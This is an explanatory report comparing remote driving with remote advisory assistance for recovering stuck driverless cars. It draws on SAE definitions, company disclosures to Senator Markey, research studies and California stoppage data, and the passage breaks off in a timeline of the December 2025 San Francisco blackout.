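# Remote driving or remote advice for autonomous vehicles: recovering stuck vehicles without adding human error

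## Driverless cars that get stuck, and the two ways to help them from a distance

Driverless cars carry passengers on public streets, mostly without help. Occasionally one stops and its software finds no acceptable way to go on. Nobody on board can drive it, so the first person to deal with it usually sits in a control centre and reaches the car over a mobile data network. Some companies let that person drive the car remotely. Others let them only answer questions or suggest a path, while the car's software continues to do all the driving. This choice affects both what can go wrong during a rescue and how often the rescue fails.

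A driverless car can get stuck in an ordinary situation. For example, a car drops off a passenger at the closed end of a dead-end street and heads back out, but a removal lorry has parked across its lane since it came in. There is a gap beside the lorry, but using it means crossing the centre line and putting two wheels on a paved verge. A human driver would look and creep through. The car's software treats the verge as off limits and has no other route, because the street has only one way out. The car stops behind the lorry and switches on its hazard lights.

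Suppose the design allows remote driving. A remote operator (the term for anyone who helps a vehicle from a distance) watches the car's camera images on a screen, takes over the steering, brakes and accelerator, and drives across the verge and past the lorry. The operator then hands the driving back to the software. A session is the whole period in which one operator helps one vehicle.

If the design allows only advice, the operator looks at the same images and draws a path through the gap. The software checks the path against its sensor data and its own limits, and the car follows the path if it passes. The car does not move if the gap is narrower than the software's clearance margin, or if the software keeps the verge off limits even if the operator's path crosses it. The operator can then try another path. If the software rejects every path, the car waits until the lorry leaves or until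 someone travels to the car and drives it away or tows it (field recovery).

*A Survey on Remote Operation of Road Vehicles* (Amador, Aramrattana and Vinel, 2022) describes the same choice at unexpected roadworks, where the software can either ask a remote assistant to authorise a change of route or hand full control to a remote driver.

### Driving and advising

Most of the vocabulary for this choice comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard that engineers call J3016, which also defines the numbered levels of driving automation. The dynamic driving task is the moment-to-moment work of driving, including steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road, responding to what happens on it, planning manoeuvres, and using lights, horn and signals so that others notice the vehicle. It does not include choosing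 a destination or a departure time. An automated driving system, or ADS, is the hardware and software that together can perform the entire dynamic driving task on a sustained basis.

Section 3.24 of the standard defines remote driving as a remote driver performing some or all of the dynamic driving task in real time. In remote assistance, defined in section 3.23, a person elsewhere responds to a particular event by giving a driverless vehicle "information or advice", so that the trip can continue "when the ADS encounters a situation it cannot manage". The ADS still performs the complete dynamic driving task. SAE International gives two examples. In the first, a vehicle meets unannounced roadworks, and the remote assistant supplies a new pathway around them, which the ADS then drives. In the second, a vehicle stops for an object that looks too large to drive over. The assistant sees on camera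 that it is an empty bag and instructs the ADS to proceed. An advisory design permits remote assistance but rules out remote driving.

According to the notes to the definitions, a remote driver also has the authority to overrule the ADS on steering and speed, but a remote assistant does not.

Remote assistance can look a lot like remote driving, for example when an assistant draws a detailed path for the car to follow. In *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026) propose to distinguish the two by where the human's input enters the vehicle's software. They divide the software's work into three stages: sensing the surroundings, planning a movement, and carrying out the plan through the steering, throttle and brakes. If the vehicle processes the input only at the sensing or planning stage, the human is assisting, and the ADS can still check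 the input, replan or override it. If the input goes straight to the controllers or actuators, the human is driving. The distinction doesn't depend on how much information the human sends or what equipment they use. Under this definition, an operator who turns a steering wheel to show that the car should go around an object is still assisting if the vehicle reads that movement only as a hint about the object.

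This proposal is not part of the standard, but it fits the standard's wording and is a useful test for anyone judging a design. A visitor cannot tell by looking around a control centre which kind of remote operation goes on there. They would have to ask the maker where the operator's input enters the vehicle's software and whether the ADS can still reject it.

The terms "teleoperation" and "remote driver" can both cause confusion. Many writers call remote driving "teleoperation" or "teledriving", while others use "teleoperation" for any kind of remote help, so SAE International avoids the word. In SAE International's standard, a "remote driver" can also be someone standing beside the car with a key fob or sitting in the back seat. The British standards body, BSI (2023), limits "remote" to mean beyond visual line of sight, which is the sense that matters for a stuck driverless car. A driver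 beyond line of sight knows the scene only through what the vehicle transmits, and everything sent in either direction arrives after a delay, called latency.

### Why the car must be able to stop without help

A vehicle that runs with nobody ready to take the wheel needs what the standard calls Level 4 automation (or Level 5, which has no limits on where it works). A Level 4 ADS performs the whole dynamic driving task within its operational design domain, meaning the places, road types, weather and other conditions it was designed for. It must also perform the fallback, the response to a serious fault or to leaving that domain, on its own, whereas at Level 3 a human must stay ready to do this. The Level 4 fallback ends in a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue.

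One reason for the requirement is simply that a passenger, who may be asleep or unable to drive, has no duty to respond. Another is the data link. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, work through a roadworks case in four steps:

1. The vehicle reaches a construction site that lies outside its operational design domain.
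2. The ADS calls a remote operator.
3. The operator guides the vehicle through the site.
4. The connection closes and the ADS carries on alone.

If the connection degrades during the third step, the operator can no longer control the vehicle properly. The ADS is outside its design conditions, so its own fallback may not work either. The vehicle might run into construction workers, or brake as hard as it can and be hit from behind. In earlier simulations of braking in a straight line on an urban road, several of the same researchers varied the braking force and the reaction time of a following driver, and found that this fallback could be unsafe.

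Brettin and colleagues conclude that a vehicle needs its own automatic fallback whether the remote human drives or advises. They would permit remote operation only where the vehicle could still bring itself to an adequate minimal risk condition. They do not base the limit on network quality because nobody can guarantee a mobile connection well enough. A remote human can therefore help a stopped vehicle get moving again, but the vehicle must be able to stop safely without that human.

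J3016 classifies systems and imposes no requirements, so the "must" here is a matter of definition. An ADS that sometimes relies on a remote person to perform the fallback is classified as Level 3, and SAE International warns against concluding from this that it is unsafe. However, the standard allows the maker of a Level 4 vehicle to bar humans from performing the fallback at all, "in order to reduce crash risk". An advisory design applies similar reasoning to getting the vehicle moving again after it has stopped.

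### Why a safe stop can still be in the way

The standard accepts a stop on the shoulder or in the vehicle's current lane as a minimal risk condition, depending on the failure and the road. The definition covers the risk of a crash but not whether other people can get past.

*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) argues chiefly that a vehicle can reach a minimal risk condition and still obstruct the people around it. The usual reasoning is that less movement means less risk. This makes sense for a car with a failing sensor, but it assumes that everyone nearby can adapt to a stationary object. In the dead-end street, the stopped car is unlikely to hit anybody, but it blocks the only gap past the lorry, so residents who could have squeezed through no longer can.

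Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, point out that a "minimal risk" stop is only the least risky state available in the circumstances, which may still be riskier than people would accept. They collected nearly thirty reasons why a vehicle might make such a stop, including hardware faults, flash ice, roadworks, lost radio contact and violent interference by passengers. The regulations and standards they reviewed require the stop but give no detailed procedure for ending it.

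An ADS that has stopped can often resume by itself once the difficulty has passed. If it cannot resume without human help, the stop is an immobilisation. The remote operator then has to understand the scene inside and outside the car, find out whether the cause of the stop has gone, and judge whether staying put is riskier than moving. Kröger and Brettin studied privately owned cars, but the operator's job would be much the same for taxi fleets. They consider errors in this job rather likely, at least until operators gain experience. Much of the judgement falls to the human whether the operator drives the car or advises it, but the two designs differ in how much effect a wrong judgement can have before something on the vehicle stops it.

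### The trade-off

Whether the choice of design matters in a given immobilisation depends on what still works.

Remote advice is enough when the ADS and the vehicle both work and the ADS lacks only information or permission. *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* (AutoVision News) describes an example from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group. Construction equipment blocks a lane, and temporary markings lead onto the shoulder, where the ADS is not normally allowed to drive. The ADS sends its sensor data to a remote assistant, who confirms that the shoulder is acceptable. The ADS then drives around the construction without anyone having to travel to the car.

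A remote driver could do the same job, perhaps with less disruption. Hans and Walter (2025), in *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving*, argue that an assistant can help only once the vehicle has stopped, while a remote driver can take over before it reaches the difficulty. Hans works for a company that provides remote driving. The difference may also be smaller than they suggest, since Shi and colleagues allow for an assistant who monitors the vehicle and steps in without waiting for a request.

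At the other extreme, the vehicle has a broken wheel or has lost its data link. Neither kind of remote operator can move it, so someone has to go out and recover it.

The two designs differ when the vehicle can move and the link works but the ADS does not drive, either because it has rejected every path, as in the dead-end street, or because it has failed. In an example of failure from SAE International, a driverless delivery vehicle on a closed campus suffers a fault and parks at the side of the road, and a remote driver drives it back to its yard. A remote assistant could not have done that, because advice needs a working ADS to act on it. These are the only cases in which remote driving can get a vehicle moving and remote advice cannot. Remote driving therefore adds little if such cases are rare on a fleet's roads, but if they are common, an advisory design leaves many vehicles standing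 in the street.

Remote driving adds a way to move a stuck vehicle, but it also allows a human to crash it. An advisory design removes that way of crashing because no human command directly reaches the steering or brakes, but it leaves some vehicles waiting for field recovery.

Both halves of that claim need checking. A remote driver can move a car only if one is available and can see well enough to drive, so this extra way to recover a stuck car may be less useful in practice than it seems. "Removes" may also be too strong a word. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told AutoVision News that under the consortium's guidance the vehicle keeps full responsibility for safe operation and the assistant has no safety-critical role. Shi and colleagues see an exception. If an assistant tells the ADS that an area is drivable after the ADS has detected an object there, the ADS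 may ignore the object and may be less able to avoid a collision. They hold that the assistant must then watch continuously, which is a safety task in the ordinary sense. The following sections examine both halves of the claim, starting with how much control the remote human should have.

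## Deciding how much control the remote human gets

Remote advice and remote driving each cover a range of designs. A remote assistant may only confirm that an object in the road is a plastic bag, or may draw the car's whole route around it. A remote driver may have full use of the steering, brakes and accelerator, or may be limited to 10 mph. Whoever designs or buys a system has to decide the highest level of control the remote human may have. A system can also offer several levels and let the operator move up when a lower one fails.

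### The ladder of control

| What the human does | Who perceives | Who decides | Who steers and brakes | What the ADS can refuse | Stops it can resolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers a factual question | ADS, with the human correcting one detail | ADS | ADS | Any movement, though it may stop guarding against an object the human dismissed | False or doubtful obstacles |
| Approves a plan | ADS, with the human checking on camera | ADS proposes, human chooses | ADS | The plan, if the scene has changed | A blocked lane where the ADS has found a way round but wants permission |
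| Suggests a path | Both | Human proposes, ADS checks | ADS | The path | Roadworks and static obstacles where the ADS has no plan of its own |
| Orders a short scripted move | Mainly the human | Human picks the move, designers fix its speed and size | Software | Depends on the design | A car that needs a little more room, or that must clear a lane |
| Drives under limits | Human, by camera, with software checks | Human | Human | Commands outside the limits, and in some designs the takeover itself | Changing scenes, and paths the ADS will not drive |
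| Drives without limits | Human, by camera | Human | Human | Nothing | Any stop where the vehicle can move, the link works and the human can see enough |

The dead-end street, where the only way past the lorry runs over an off-limits verge, shows how the levels of control differ. An assistant who can only answer questions could confirm that the verge is firm and empty, which helps if the software then treats it as drivable. Being able to approve plans doesn't help, because the software has no plan to offer. Suggesting a path works only if the software allows paths over the verge. A scripted move could back the car up a metre or two for a better view or angle. A remote driver could cross the verge, unless the limits on remote driving also rule it out.

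Answering, approving and suggesting all count as remote assistance, but a scripted move can be either remote assistance or remote driving. Shi and colleagues propose treating a command to creep forward as assistance if it goes to the planning software, and as driving if it goes straight to the throttle. They also describe a separate category from earlier work, "remote intervention", for one-off commands that override the ADS without sustained driving, such as releasing a vehicle to continue its trip, ordering a safe stop or switching the ADS off.

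Researchers disagree about how to classify another borderline design, trajectory guidance, in which the human sets the path and speed and the vehicle follows them. Brecht, Gehrke and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements*, class it as remote driving. Hans and Walter cite that paper but list trajectory guidance under remote assistance, so a supplier's label is a poor guide to how much control the human has.

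### One request in an advisory design

On 3 February 2026 Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven US companies to ask how their remote staff work. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, replied for Aurora, which makes self-driving trucks, and the other six companies sent letters of their own. Motional, a robotaxi company, included a worked example, which goes roughly like this:

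1. The vehicle meets unusual traffic controls in a pickup area. It recognises that it needs help and comes to a safe stop.
2. It sends a request to the control centre, with information about the situation and a plan that it proposes.
3. An agent looks at the views from the exterior cameras and sensors. The agent approves the plan or suggests another one, such as two lane changes in a row to get past the congestion.
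4. The ADS checks its surroundings again at the moment of execution. If it detects an object in the planned path, it does not proceed, whatever the agent suggested.
5. If the way is clear, the ADS drives the manoeuvre itself.
6. If nobody can solve the problem remotely, the vehicle stays in its minimal risk condition and Motional may send field staff.

Between the second and third steps, the centre has to find the right person. Tener and Lanir (2025), in *Guiding, not Driving*, envisage a control centre where software ranks the waiting requests by features such as urgency and vehicle type, then matches each with a suitable operator. Waymo told Markey that it sends a request only to an agent certified for that kind of task.

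A vehicle does not necessarily sit idle while it waits. According to Waymo, an answer takes seconds on average, and its ADS resolves the "vast majority" of requests before an agent replies. Some requests come from cars that could have continued without help. Counting requests would therefore greatly overstate how often Waymo cars are stuck.

A car can also refuse a suggestion temporarily. Waymo describes a recorded case in which an assistant suggested a route and the car waited because a cyclist was about to enter it. Once the road was clear, the car backed up to make space, then rejoined the road when the assistant proposed it. The check that made the car wait for the cyclist would also keep a car stopped if its software wrongly registered the route as still blocked.

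### What seven US companies allow

Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Waymo and Zoox all told Markey that their remote staff cannot drive. They put the staff at slightly different points on the ladder:

- **Aurora's** specialists give information or advice, for example about an unusual road closure. The truck acts on it only if and when it finds a safe way to do so. If nobody answers, the truck should still be able to make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway.
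- **May Mobility's** agents suggest driving choices, or approve ones that the vehicle proposes, when these may go beyond its pre-approved behaviour. The ADS can reject, adjust or delay what they suggest. The agents have no access to the systems that control speed, braking and steering.
- **Motional's** agents mostly approve or suggest path plans. In limited circumstances, such as an emergency scene, they may also direct the vehicle to move or to stop safely.
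- **Nuro's** assistants give "limited, structured input", which the ADS can override if it creates a risk.
- **Zoox's** staff can see what the ADS detects and what it intends to do next. They can assess a scene or suggest a path, and the ADS decides whether and how to follow.
- **Waymo's** agents do jobs that range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle.

Waymo also has a tool that gives the remote human more control. If a car has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a high-speed road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to move forward at 2 mph, for a short distance and at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. At that speed, moving 15 metres would take about 17 seconds. Waymo does not count this as remote driving. The result of Shi and colleagues' test would depend on whether the ADS can refuse the movement once it has begun,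 which Waymo's description does not specify.

As of 17 February, Waymo had never used the tool outside training. Its cars have since stopped driving on most of the roads it built the tool for. In November 2026, Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reported that California regulators had banned the company's cars from the state's freeways, and that Waymo had then suspended interstate driving nationwide.

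Tesla is the exception. Its operators can give advice, change the vehicle's path and issue set commands, including a "nudge" that slowly moves the car a short distance forwards or backwards. If everything else has failed, they may drive. An operator can take over only when the vehicle is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive at up to 10 mph. Tesla's letter also lists a requirement that the vehicle be at a standstill when direct input begins, which is stricter than the 2 mph rule a few pages earlier. Before the vehicle accepts any commands, its software checks the connection quality and the health of its systems.

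The ADS must also grant direct access. Tesla does not explain what happens if the ADS is too impaired to do so, which is when remote driving would be most useful. The later section on reported crashes covers whether the speed limits prevent crashes.

The letters describe what each design permits but not how often anyone uses it. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, says all seven companies refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many stops end with the vehicle refusing a suggestion and field staff travelling to it, or how often Tesla's operators reach the last resort.

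The kind of help a fleet needs can change within a few years, so a design that suits this year's stops may suit the next software version less well. Motional reports that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 but about 6% by March 2026, which it credits to better lane changing and obstacle avoidance. It did not disclose the total number of interactions, so we can't tell from these shares whether requests became rarer.

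### The reasons companies give

Tesla allows remote driving so that an operator can promptly move a car that is in a bad position, without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee to reach it.

Waymo says it has never used remote driving because it is far more sensitive to delay than remote advice is. Zoox similarly argues that if an assistant is looking at an outdated image, the car will not act on guidance that conflicts with its own sensor data. This is a good safeguard against late advice, provided that the car's sensors and software interpret the scene correctly. Markey's office doubts that the cars always refuse bad advice, because of a school-bus incident examined in a later section.

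Aurora also cites security as a reason to rule out remote driving. Its trucks accept no remote commands for steering, braking or acceleration, so an intruder who got into the system could not drive them either. Tesla allows remote driving, so it has to protect that capability with encrypted links, hardware-based login for operators and the checks described above.

Hans and Walter suspect that most robotaxi developers, who build their own remote systems, choose remote assistance simply because it is easier to add to an existing ADS. The human replaces some of the perception input, and the rest of the software runs unchanged. This is only their impression, and Hans's employer sells remote driving. It is still a fair warning to buyers, who can't tell from a system's ease of integration which kinds of stops their fleet will meet.

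Their own method is to work out what the ADS cannot handle in its operating area. They apply it to driverless trucks that travel between freight hubs, mainly on highways. At a toll or weigh station, advice is usually enough, because the scene is static and the main difficulty is understanding the staff. Where lane markings are missing for several miles, they favour remote driving, because an assistant can settle one local problem but cannot take over for the whole stretch. On remote highways with patchy coverage, they prefer advice, because a dropped connection disrupts it much less than remote driving.

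### Baidu's remote drivers

The Chinese company Baidu chose remote driving early. When it showed its driverless taxis in Beijing in 2020, Traffic Technology Today quoted a company vice president who named a "5G Remote Driving Service" as one of the system's three core components. Electronic Design's *Autonomous Driving Demo Uses Just a 5G Remote Backup Driver* describes a button in the car that passengers could press to call for help, and a remote driver would then take over.

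The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith rode in Baidu's cars in Wuhan and Waymo's in San Francisco in early 2025. In *Comparing Robotaxis*, he writes that Baidu's remote drivers steer, brake and accelerate with controls like those in a vehicle. He mentions no speed cap. On one congested freeway, his car got stuck between two streams of merging traffic, and he suspects that a remote driver eventually got it out. The car drove more assertively during the stretches when he suspected remote driving, though the steering wheel moved more gradually.

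Smith could not confirm whether or when a human was driving, and a few rides cannot show how safe the service is. But if his guess about the freeway is right, the rescue happened in moving traffic, which is much harder than driving a stopped car to the kerb at 10 mph.

He also did not know whether a Baidu car could stop safely by itself if no remote driver responded. If it could not, he thinks Level 3 would arguably be a better classification than Baidu's Level 4. He applies the same test to a Waymo car that waits for advice in a traffic lane, where a human driver would not pause.

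### The Munich comparison

Brecht and colleagues, at the Technical University of Munich, tried to find the smallest set of remote operation designs that could deal with most stops. They first analysed 2,629 disengagements (occasions when an automated system switched off) reported to California's Department of Motor Vehicles between December 2020 and November 2021. A remote operator could in principle deal with the causes of about four fifths of them, most often problems with object detection (708) or path planning (669). Another 272 came from faulty actuators or software components, which the researchers think no remote operator could resolve, including a remote driver. Remote driving may therefore rescue fewer broken vehicles than expected, because the driver's commands still need working computers and actuators in the vehicle.

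The researchers then invited eight experts to a workshop and showed them five simulated scenes in which a car had stopped:

- bad weather made it detect an obstacle that was not there, in a one-way street;
- unmapped roadworks had changed the lanes;
- it kept giving way to a car that someone had parked badly at a junction;
- a parked vehicle blocked its lane, and the way round crossed a solid centre line;
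- it could not bring itself to turn left through a gap in busy oncoming traffic.

The experts compared six designs. In perception modification, the human corrects the vehicle's model of its surroundings. In collaborative planning, the vehicle offers paths and the human picks one. In waypoint guidance, the human marks points for the vehicle to follow. Direct control is remote driving, and shared control adds software that overrides unsafe inputs, for example to avoid a collision. The sixth design was trajectory guidance. In the table, 1 is the best rank, and some designs tied.

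| Design | False obstacle | Roadworks | Badly parked car | Blocked lane | Busy left turn | Least risk from operator error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception modification | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Collaborative planning | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Waypoint guidance | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Trajectory guidance | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Shared control | 6 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Direct control | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 6 |

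Besides the risk from operator error, the experts rated time to complete the task, robustness to network trouble, mental demand and controllability, meaning how well the operator can judge a situation and carry out a response. Direct control came last on everything except controllability, where it came first. Perception modification was the quickest, least demanding and most robust, but came last on controllability.

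Giving the remote human less control does not always reduce risk. In perception modification, the human does not control the path, yet the experts judged an operator's mistake more dangerous there than in collaborative planning or waypoint guidance. A likely reason is that a mistaken path must still pass the vehicle's obstacle check, whereas a mistaken correction to the vehicle's perception changes the information that check relies on.

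Shared control has a related weakness, because the software that protects the remote driver from a collision can stop the car for the same false detection that stopped the ADS. Shared control came last for the false obstacle, and Brecht and colleagues warn that it may perform badly when the vehicle detects things that are not there. They recommend letting the operator correct or overrule the vehicle's perception while driving, but that also lets the operator override a correct detection.

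The recommended set was shared control, collaborative planning and perception modification. The experts preferred advice when the problem is visible, static and clearly defined, and remote driving when the scene keeps changing, the car must negotiate with other road users, or advice would take many separate decisions. This makes it hard to set limits on remote driving. A 10 mph cap matters little when a car has to get out of a lane, but a car that cannot accelerate normally needs a longer gap to join fast traffic.

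The recommendation conflicts with the practice of the six US companies that rule out remote driving, but it is not strong evidence against that practice. The workshop experts watched recordings and gave ratings, but nobody operated a vehicle, and three of the eight experts came from teleoperation companies. The researchers also built the scenes so that every design could solve them, and assumed that the whole ADS was working. The workshop therefore could not measure how often remote driving succeeds where advice is impossible, and those cases are the main argument for having it.

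Brecht and colleagues found few experiments in their review. Each one compared another design with direct control, so none tested two forms of advice against each other. In these studies, shared control led to fewer collisions than direct control, and perception modification put less mental load on operators. Trajectory guidance coped better with latency but took longer, and its only test was in simulation.

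### Commands for a remote assistant

An advisory design also needs a set of commands. Pressing a button marked "bypass from left" could be quicker than drawing a path, if the car responds as the operator expects. In an earlier study by Tener and Lanir, *Devising a High-Level Command Language for the Teleoperation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), 17 people with remote operation experience watched simulated road scenes and named the commands they would use.

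The researchers sorted the answers into six groups by whether they concerned communication, route, pace, driving mode, camera view or position in the lane. The most frequent answer was "take manual control", with 72 mentions. "Continue" came up 51 times, "reroute" 45, "pull over" 41 and "overtake" or "bypass" 39.

This is surprising because the study set out to find commands that would make manual control unnecessary. The result may partly reflect habit, since most participants had learned the job by operating ground vehicles remotely. It also counts what people said they wanted, and nobody checked whether the other commands would have been enough. Tener and Lanir concluded that remote driving would remain necessary as a fallback in many situations.

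Seven of the participants later looked at sample screens and found problems with some simple commands. Five were reluctant to use "continue" for a fallen tree, and most thought it too risky for merging into heavy traffic. "Progress slowly" was ambiguous. One participant asked whether the car would keep rolling or move a fixed distance and stop, and suggested defining the command as half a metre. Another suggestion was to have the car move while the operator holds the button down.

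Those two versions would give the operator different levels of control. If the command moves the car a fixed half-metre, a delayed signal changes when the car moves but not how far. If the car moves for as long as the operator holds a button, its stopping point depends on the operator's reaction and on the link, much as in remote driving, unless the ADS stops the car first.

Tener and Lanir's 2025 prototype puts the commands on a tablet and keeps a steering wheel and pedals at the same workstation. The screen always shows whether the vehicle, a remote assistant or a remote driver is in control. Tener and Lanir expect commands to be faster and safer than remote driving, and they base the safety claim partly on Waymo's low crash rate. But that rate describes ordinary driving, and a car requests help in situations its software has trouble handling.

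The design assumes that the vehicle can usually identify why it stopped, because the tablet offers commands that fit that reason. A car that mistakes a shadow for a fallen tree would offer ways around the tree, when it only needs permission to go straight on. The operator at Tener and Lanir's workstation could steer the car remotely if the commands didn't help, but an advisory design has no such backup, so its list must include a command that works.

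## Estimating the harm of a vehicle that cannot move

If no command works, the car stays where it stopped. The harm can range from a lost taxi fare to a delayed ambulance, so the number of stops is a poor measure of the harm an advisory design causes. A better estimate accounts for what caused each kind of stop, where the car is standing, how long it will stay there and who needs the space.

### What keeps a car from moving

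The cause matters because it largely determines how long the stop lasts and what will end it. Common causes include:

- The car has asked for help and nobody has answered yet.
- An operator has answered, but the ADS rejects every suggestion.
- Other vehicles have boxed the car in.
- The car has touched something, and company procedure keeps it there until an employee has looked at it.
- A tyre, the battery, the brakes or the ADS has failed.
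- The data link or the company's servers have failed.

Remote driving is the remedy for rejected suggestions and some ADS failures, but unanswered requests call for more staff or for cars that request help less often.

The cause also affects how many cars stop at once. A burst tyre stops one car, but a failed server or a surge of unanswered requests for help can stop dozens within minutes. San Francisco has worried about such group stoppages for years. Cruise, a robotaxi company that has since shut down, said its cars would sometimes "enter a fail state" and stop for long periods, according to Fortune's *Waymo and Cruise ditched safety drivers* (2023).

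### Where the car is standing

| Place | Who bears the harm | How the harm develops |
|---|---|---|
| Parking bay | The passenger and the operator | Slowly; an extra hour costs little |
| Quiet street | Residents, deliveries, anyone who needs an ambulance | Almost none until someone has to get past and can't |
| Junction | Traffic from several directions, buses, people crossing | Quickly, as queues reach the next junction |
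| Live freeway lane | People in the car and in the vehicles coming up behind | Severe at once, before approaching drivers have slowed down |
| Rail crossing | People in the car and on the train | None until a train comes, then possibly catastrophic |
| Emergency scene | Patients, firefighters, people in a burning building | From the first minute |

Rear-end collisions are the main danger on a fast road. A driver at 65 mph covers about 29 metres every second, so the first drivers reach a stopped car long before a remote operator has understood the scene. Neither remote driving nor remote advice does much for those drivers, whose safety depends on where the ADS stopped the car. Once traffic has backed up, the danger moves to the end of the queue. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, a review of crash reports of all kinds, includes a case where the vehicle hit was two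 places behind the Waymo.

On a quiet street, the harm depends on whether anyone needs to pass. Suppose an emergency vehicle uses the street once a week on average. A car that blocks it for half an hour has about a 0.3% chance of being in the way (30 of the week's 10,080 minutes). The same half hour outside a fire station is far more dangerous. *First responders say Waymo robotaxis delays emergencies* (AI Directory), a secondary account, reports that the head of San Francisco's fire department told the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, that Waymo cars now frequently block station exits. In July 2026, NHTSA said it had found a "pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders and demanded a solution from their makers (Moon, 2026, *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*).

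*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes how the city's firefighters deal with a stalled robotaxi. They first walk up to the car and try hand signals. If that fails, they talk to the company through the car's outside speaker and microphone. If the company's staff cannot reposition the car remotely, they may release it to the firefighters, who drive it out of the way. This field recovery involves no travel time, but it takes firefighters away from the emergency they came for.

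Waymo tells riders in a car that cannot proceed to stay seated with their seatbelts on, though they may leave if they judge it best. The choice hardly matters in a parking bay, but on a freeway both staying and getting out are dangerous, and passengers have to choose without knowing how long the wait will be. They may also have a reason to leave quickly. *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* (Small, 2026), drawing on a New York Times report, describes a Waymo that drove over an exploding firework in San Francisco on 4 July 2026 with Rose Peterson inside. The car smelled as if it was on fire and then stalled at the next intersection.

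### How the harm grows with time

Traffic delay grows much faster than the length of the stop. Suppose *a* cars arrive each minute, *b* can squeeze past the stopped car, and *c* could pass if the road were clear, where *b* is smaller than *a* and *a* is smaller than *c*. After *T* minutes the queue holds (*a* − *b*)*T* cars. When the stopped car leaves, the queue shrinks by *c* − *a* cars a minute. The waiting time of all the cars adds up to:

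total delay = ½ × (*a* − *b*) × *T*² × (*c* − *b*) / (*c* − *a*)

On a street where 10 cars arrive each minute, 6 can get past the obstruction, and 20 could pass if the road were clear, a two-minute blockage causes about 11 vehicle-minutes of delay. A 20-minute blockage causes 1,120, a hundred times the delay for a stop ten times as long, not counting queues that spill back into other junctions. If a design ends most stops quickly but leaves a few for field recovery, those few can therefore cause most of its traffic delay.

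Stalled cars can also trap one another. *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness* (Zhou, 2025) describes a video from early December 2025 in which a Waymo facing uphill had lightly collided with a second, which was apparently pulling out of a driveway. Both stopped, blocking a third Waymo. A resident who had just left his garage was stuck behind the third car.

An employee eventually came to get the cars moved. MotorBiscuit's *3 Waymo Crash and Standoff Traps SF Neighborhood* suggests two explanations. One car may have needed to reverse a few feet the wrong way up a one-way road, or Waymo may make cars wait for an employee whenever two vehicles touch. In the first case, a remote driver could probably have cleared the road at once. In the second, Waymo's procedure would have made the remote driver wait too.

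### Recorded stops and recovery times

California has the most useful public records. Its Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) counts a "stoppage event" when a driverless car stops for at least 120 seconds and cannot proceed without outside assistance. Before the CPUC decision that created the stoppage reports, companies had to report collisions and citations but gave no detail about cars that, in the decision's words, "have stopped and are not moving when they should be".

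Platform Aeronaut, an independent index of these filings, lists 935 stoppage records for Zoox's driverless cars between April and June 2026. Zoox reported about 36,000 trips in those months, including trips with a safety driver. Its driverless trip files contain about 50,000 rows, some of which may not be completed trips. These two counts give roughly one stoppage for every 40 to 55 trips. Many of the stoppages may have been short waits that bothered nobody, so this rate is closer to an upper limit on harmful stops than an estimate of them.

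The same calculation is not possible for Waymo, which is far larger. Waymo reported about 4 million trips in California in the first half of 2025, but its public stoppage-incident files for those two quarters have only one row each in Platform Aeronaut's index. Companies can claim confidentiality for these tables, and Waymo does, so the single rows are presumably what remains after redaction.

Field recovery times are even harder to find. San Francisco's Traffic Management Center phones Waymo when one of its cars blocks a street. *Waymos Are a Huge Drain on Public Resources, Government Data Shows* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that these calls have averaged about 20 minutes since 2024, based on records obtained by Fast Company. The car may have moved before or after the call ended. Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* describes a driver who sat behind two Waymos at an intersection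 for 50 minutes before she called the police.

A California bill, SB 1246, would require technicians to reach the scene within 10 minutes of an accident or a first responder's request, according to the California Legislature's analysis. Reports from Texas describe individual incidents but give no totals. The most serious was in Austin on 1 March 2026, when a Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting (KQED, *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026).

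### The San Francisco blackout

The best-documented case is the power cut of 20 December 2025, when a fire at a substation blacked out nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns, but sometimes a car first sends a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to cross, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced these checks early on out of caution, and that they had worked well in smaller outages.

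Waymo (2026), in a filing to the CPUC, and SFMTA, writing for the city's emergency services, together give this timeline:

- **12:00 pm:** Some signals are already dark. Waymo reports no notable trouble in the first hours.
- **2:20 pm:** The first fire crew reaches the burning substation and finds a Waymo blocking traffic. Firefighters have to move it so that more units can get in.
- **About 3:00 pm:** Waymo starts calling cars back because its own facilities have lost power. Around the same time, 911 dispatchers start phoning its hotline for first responders.
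- **About 5:00 pm:** Confirmation requests rise far above their usual level, and cars wait longer for answers, some of them at dark junctions.
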